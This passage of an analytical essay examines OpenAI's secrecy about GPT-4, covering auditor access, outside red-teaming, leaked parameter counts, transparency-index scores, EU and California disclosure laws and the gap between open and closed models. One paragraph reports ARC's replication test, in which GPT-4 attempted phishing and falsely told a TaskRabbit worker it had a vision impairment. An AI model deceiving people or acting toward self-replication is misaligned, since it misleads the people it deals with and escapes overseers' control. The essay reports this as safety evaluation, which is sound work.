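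The safety reason is weakest for training data. A list of sources might help someone plant misleading text where OpenAI would later collect it, but this risk is small compared with what auditors lose. They need the data to check for bias, gaps, private information and copied work. OpenAI said it had removed personal information where feasible, and it described a filter for erotic text that combined trained classifiers with a list of words, but outsiders still had to guess about other kinds of content. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, later told CNBC that the lack of basic details about GPT-4's training and test data was an obstacle to accountability.

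Sutskever was right that data is valuable to a rival, but OpenAI had options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Stanford researchers would have given a point for any reasonable system that let outsiders search the data, even one that limited who could use it and how often. An artist could then have looked for a picture, or a researcher for a test question, without getting a copy of the dataset. OpenAI offered no such system, though one would have addressed the safety worry and most of the competitive one. It would also have made lawsuits easier.

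Secrecy makes the most sense for the training method. A detailed recipe, with the settings that worked and the experiments that failed, would save a competitor a great deal of time and money, and would also let it build a model as capable as GPT-4 without the safety training. The recipe is less useful to an auditor, because most of the settings don't show how the finished model behaves with users. Anyone who believes that a faster race is dangerous therefore has good reason to keep the training method secret.

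OpenAI split the method roughly this way, hiding how it had trained the original model but publishing much of the safety training. For instance, to reduce invented claims, OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list the false claims in its answer, rewrite the answer without them and check again, for up to five rounds. It then used pairs of original and corrected answers to train the model that scores responses in RLHF. The split is sensible but not clean, because a chatbot that makes fewer things up is safer and also sells better. OpenAI published this technique even though it helps rivals too.

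### The outsiders who had access

Sutskever granted that there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards. If more people studied the models, he said, everyone would learn more about them. He answered that OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access to its systems. This would be a strong reply if those institutions could do the work that everyone else could not.

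In the most important test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then tested whether this system, given a cloud server and a small amount of money, could earn more and set up further copies. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring workers through the website TaskRabbit. When one worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment that made it hard to see images. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

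But ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks in the test. Someone who stole the weights could do that and might end up with a more capable system than the one ARC saw. ARC also had no access to the version that OpenAI launched, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need both before anyone could reliably judge the launched model. ARC called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up Against The NIST AI Risk Management Framework?*. When the testers later examined the launch version, it completed three more tasks than the early one, but they still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. The limited access therefore doesn't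 seem to have hidden a serious danger.

ARC needed the right version of the model and permission to train it, and a fuller technical report, even one that gave the number of parameters, would have provided neither. Schmidt needed to know what went into the model, which even unlimited access to the finished model wouldn't have shown.

The other outside testers could report only the failures they thought to look for. OpenAI admitted that its 50-odd experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably influenced which risks they noticed and how they tested for them. Aviv Ovadya, one of the experts, concluded that such testing "alone is not enough". A description of the training data would have suggested other failures to look for.

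Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Verge that OpenAI had good reasons not to share more, but that the concentration of power was a valid concern and individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions. She wanted agreed rules, with independent third parties examining a model's risks and whether releasing it makes sense. METR, formerly ARC's testing team, holds a similar view about any AI that poses a significant risk of global catastrophe.

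Whittlestone's proposal suits the training method especially well, because an independent body could review the method in confidence without revealing it to rivals. OpenAI's promise to show further details to unnamed third parties was a much weaker version of this. The third parties would only advise OpenAI, which would presumably choose them and would still decide how much to publish.

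## Whether the predictions made in 2023 came true

### The leaks

Commenters on the AI-risk forum disagreed in March 2023 about how long OpenAI could keep the details of GPT-4 secret. One said it would be very surprising if they didn't leak within a week, and thought OpenAI might plant false leaks to cause confusion. Another thought the secret would last about three months.

The prediction that GPT-4's details would come out in three months was about right. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or about 1.76 trillion in total. In July SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reported that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 parts and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Neither named a source.

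Both were describing a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts called experts. Each token passes through only a few of the experts, so the model can have a huge number of parameters without using all of them at every step. SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4 uses about 280 billion parameters per token. The rule from the GPT-3 paper, six operations per parameter per token, then gives the training compute:

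6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

SemiAnalysis's figure was almost the same. If it is right, the forum commenter who guessed 3 × 10²⁵ in March, based on a bank's chip count, was about 40% too high. The paper that estimated 17 trillion parameters was wrong by a factor of about nine.

The numbers are consistent with each other, but this is weak evidence because someone may have calculated one of them from the others. Hotz and SemiAnalysis may also have heard the same rumor, though they disagree about the number of experts. The best support came in March 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that OpenAI's state-of-the-art model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. Huang didn't name GPT-4, but he was in a good position to know because Nvidia makes OpenAI's chips. OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed any of these figures.

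GPT-4's size and general design probably did leak, at about the time predicted. This helped competitors more than scientists, because a company can plan around a figure that is probably right, while a researcher trying to explain why GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 needs to be certain of it. The full training recipe and the list of failed experiments, which one commenter had thought would help a new competitor most, have apparently stayed secret.

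### Whether other laboratories copied OpenAI

William Falcon's worry about a "bad precedent" looked justified within two months. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model had given the number of parameters, 540 billion, but its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 left out the model's size and the details of its architecture. Anthropic didn't disclose the size of its first Claude model either, but that is weaker evidence of copying because the model launched on the same day as GPT-4.

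The best record of what happened next is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that in 2024 gave GPT-4 no point for disclosing the amount of its training compute. The index scores each company and its main model on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. The points are for disclosure, not good conduct. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a company that admitted to paying its workers less than a living wage would still get the point for saying so. For some questions, a company could get the point by explaining why it wouldn't answer.

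In the first edition, in October 2023, OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4, Google 40 for PaLM 2 and Anthropic 36 for Claude 2. The companies could contest their scores before publication. *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that eight of the ten did, asking for 8.75 more points on average and getting 1.25. OpenAI scored 48 even though it had just refused to describe its model, because only about a third of the questions concern how a company builds its model. The rest cover matters such as risks, terms of use and privacy, which OpenAI had written a good deal about.

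OpenAI gained a point in May 2024 and then lost 14 in the edition of December 2025, which left it with 35 for its o3 model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also give results by topic:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, October 2023 | 48 (GPT-4) | 40 (PaLM 2) | 36 (Claude 2) |
| Total, December 2025 | 35 (o3) | 41 (Gemini 2.5) | 46 (Claude 4) |
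| How it acquired the data, 2025 | 8% | 33% | 25% |
| Properties of the data, 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Compute, 2025 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Basic information on the model, 2025 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Risks, 2025 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model, 2025 | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The totals are a poor measure of change because the team rewrote the test between 2024 and 2025. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. The team deliberately made several questions stricter, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could easily have lost points. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, and some of that drop is surely due to the new test.

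The zero and near-zero scores in 2025 were for the same items that OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. Two of the three companies scored zero for basic information such as the model's size and architecture. OpenAI had also become slightly more secretive about hardware. GPT-4 had earned a point because OpenAI named Microsoft as the hardware's owner, but o3 earned nothing for compute, although nine of the thirteen companies said whose machines they had used.

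None of the thirteen adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their test questions. The GPT-4 report had given a figure for this overlap on every exam. On this point, the report that critics had complained about was more open than what the industry was publishing two and a half years later.

A company can release a model's weights without properly describing the model. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google published a report on Gemini 2.5, a closed model, but so late that British lawmakers complained.

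IBM did not follow OpenAI's example. It scored 95 and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it. But IBM had less to protect than OpenAI, because it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. It also had more customers who ask questions, because it sells mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least.

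The prediction was right about the leading laboratories, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's report was the cause. Late in 2022, before the report came out, a researcher who had traced the origins of nine GPT-3-like models gave a 70% chance that the top three developers would be more closed in every following year. Most of the reasons, such as protecting a lead and commercial secrets, would have applied without GPT-4. But the same researcher found that even the leading companies had nearly always published their models' designs and training settings until then, so OpenAI did depart from common practice. It's hard to say whether Google would otherwise have continued that practice for much longer.

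### What the law now requires

Governments have reversed some of this secrecy, mostly for the benefit of officials. Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The required contents closely resemble OpenAI's list of omissions and include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method, the compute, and the source of the data. Officials must keep the documentation confidential, so researchers like Falcon or Luccioni get none of it. Developers of some freely licensed open models don't have to keep this documentation, but they must have published the weights and the architecture.

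The public gets a summary of the training data. Under the EU's template, the summary lists the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the largest sources. It doesn't include the data itself, so nobody can use it to search for a particular test question or picture.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It covers only data, but developers must publish the entire disclosure on their websites. The law requires only a "high-level summary", which must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. Developers can give the amount of data in rough ranges. A separate California law on the risks of the most advanced models covers safety plans and incidents, and doesn't require developers to disclose details such as the number of layers in a network.

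Ben Schmidt wanted to know what was in the data, and these laws would give him part of an answer. They also come fairly close to Jess Whittlestone's proposal for independent examination, at least in Europe. They do very little about the complaint that outsiders can't reproduce the work.

### Whether open release came to look unwise

Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would consider releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that this was his personal view, that not everyone at OpenAI shared it, and that changing the strategy wasn't the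 company's highest priority.

Altman was answering a question about weights, so he wasn't apologizing for the GPT-4 report. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the weights of its R1 model that same month, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. Altman may have changed his views on principle, but OpenAI also had a strong new competitor whose model was free.

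OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025 (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026), and described them in much more detail than GPT-4. The accompanying document gives the number of parameters (about 117 billion in the larger model), the number of layers and experts, the type of chip and the hours of chip time. OpenAI did not disclose the training data. Still, it was willing to publish most of the items on the 2023 list for models that weren't its best, which suggests that a parameter count was never dangerous in itself.

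Other companies went further and released models close to the best available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model by then scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

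Other measurements are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research organization, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A likely explanation is that some open models score higher on public benchmarks because their training data included the questions or because they were trained specifically for those tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap. These comparisons also leave out closed models that the laboratories haven't released, so the real gap is probably larger.

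Sutskever's prediction has failed as stated, since it isn't obvious to everyone that releasing open models is unwise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. But Mozilla advocates for open software, and a political decision doesn't settle whether the releases are safe. Sutskever was worried about very capable models, and the short gap between closed and open models makes that worry more pressing. If a closed model became able to help with something terrible, people could download an open one with the same ability within three to ten months, and nobody could recall it.

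People who wanted to run such models themselves had their own forum by then, r/LocalLLaMA, which is named after Meta's LLaMA but now covers any model that members can run on their own machines. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum and read a sample closely. Their data begin on 10 March 2023, four days before the GPT-4 report, so the report can't have prompted the forum's creation. Members gave practical reasons for choosing open models, such as privacy, freedom from censorship, and not having a company change the model they were using.

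Lee and colleagues distinguish "purists" from "pragmatists" on the forum. One group of purists accepts a model as open source only if its developer publishes the data and code as well as the weights, because otherwise nobody can rebuild it. One researcher in this group complained that "not a single paper since transformers" was replicable. That is an exaggeration, but researchers made the same complaint about GPT-4. Pragmatists are content with weights they can use, which is mostly what developers have released. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully disclosed how its data was prepared.

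### Whether safety overtook competition as the reason

Sutskever also expected safety to become a stronger reason for secrecy than it was in 2023. There is some evidence that it has become a stronger reason for restricting access to models. In November 2026 OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). A company that only wanted money would sell such a model to anyone who could pay. The obvious reason to restrict it is that attackers as well as defenders can use a tool that finds security holes.

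But this decision is about who may use a model. The critics in 2023 were asking about methods, and on methods the case for Sutskever's prediction is much weaker. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google gave security as a reason for withholding some items, but they suggest that companies withhold the most secret items for other reasons, data because of copyright lawsuits and compute because of competitive advantage. They also list three reasons that some companies gave for refusing to take part in the index, none of them about safety. One company said it wasn't really an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

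The scores for o3 show that OpenAI disclosed a lot about risks and safeguards and nothing about compute, as it had in the GPT-4 report. One would expect this both from a company protecting itself from rivals and from one that sincerely believed in the racing argument, so we can't infer OpenAI's motive from the pattern. Anyone who defends the secrecy on safety grounds therefore needs to show that it actually slows rivals down.

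### How much secrecy slows rivals

The researcher who traced the nine GPT-3-like models estimated that publishing all of the training settings for such a model, like the learning rate and batch size, would save a rival about 8% of the compute cost of replicating it, with a 90% confidence range of 1% to 20%. For GPT-3, that came to $440,000, with a range of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

Reusing another model's settings saves time because a lab doesn't have to search for good ones. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, based the settings for its 20-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford a search. The researcher guessed that this saved two weeks, though possibly as little as nothing or as much as six weeks. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner. Meta, which had far more engineers, would have saved only about two weeks on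 its own copy of GPT-3.

These are one person's estimates from a few cases, and the wide ranges reflect that. They still suggest that secrecy is a bigger obstacle for volunteers and universities than for the large companies OpenAI was racing. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. If the 8% figure applied to GPT-4, the settings would have been worth about $8 million, which would not have decided whether Google competed. But the figure may not apply, because it covers only settings for a design that everyone already knew, and GPT-4 apparently had a less familiar one. Knowing that a mixture of experts works at that scale could have been worth much more to a rival than knowing the learning rate.

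One rough check on this prediction is how long rivals took to catch up. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020, and Meta released its open copy two years later. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with almost no description, and 16 months later, in July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1. By Raschka's measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind the best closed models, which put it level with closed models newer than GPT-4.

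Copying got faster because ChatGPT had convinced companies that language models were worth billions, and they bought chips and hired people accordingly, not because OpenAI hid the details. With full details of GPT-4, Meta might have needed 15 months, or 10, and two cases this different aren't enough to determine which. The dates do limit how much secrecy could have helped OpenAI, since a well-funded rival caught up with GPT-4 within 16 months.
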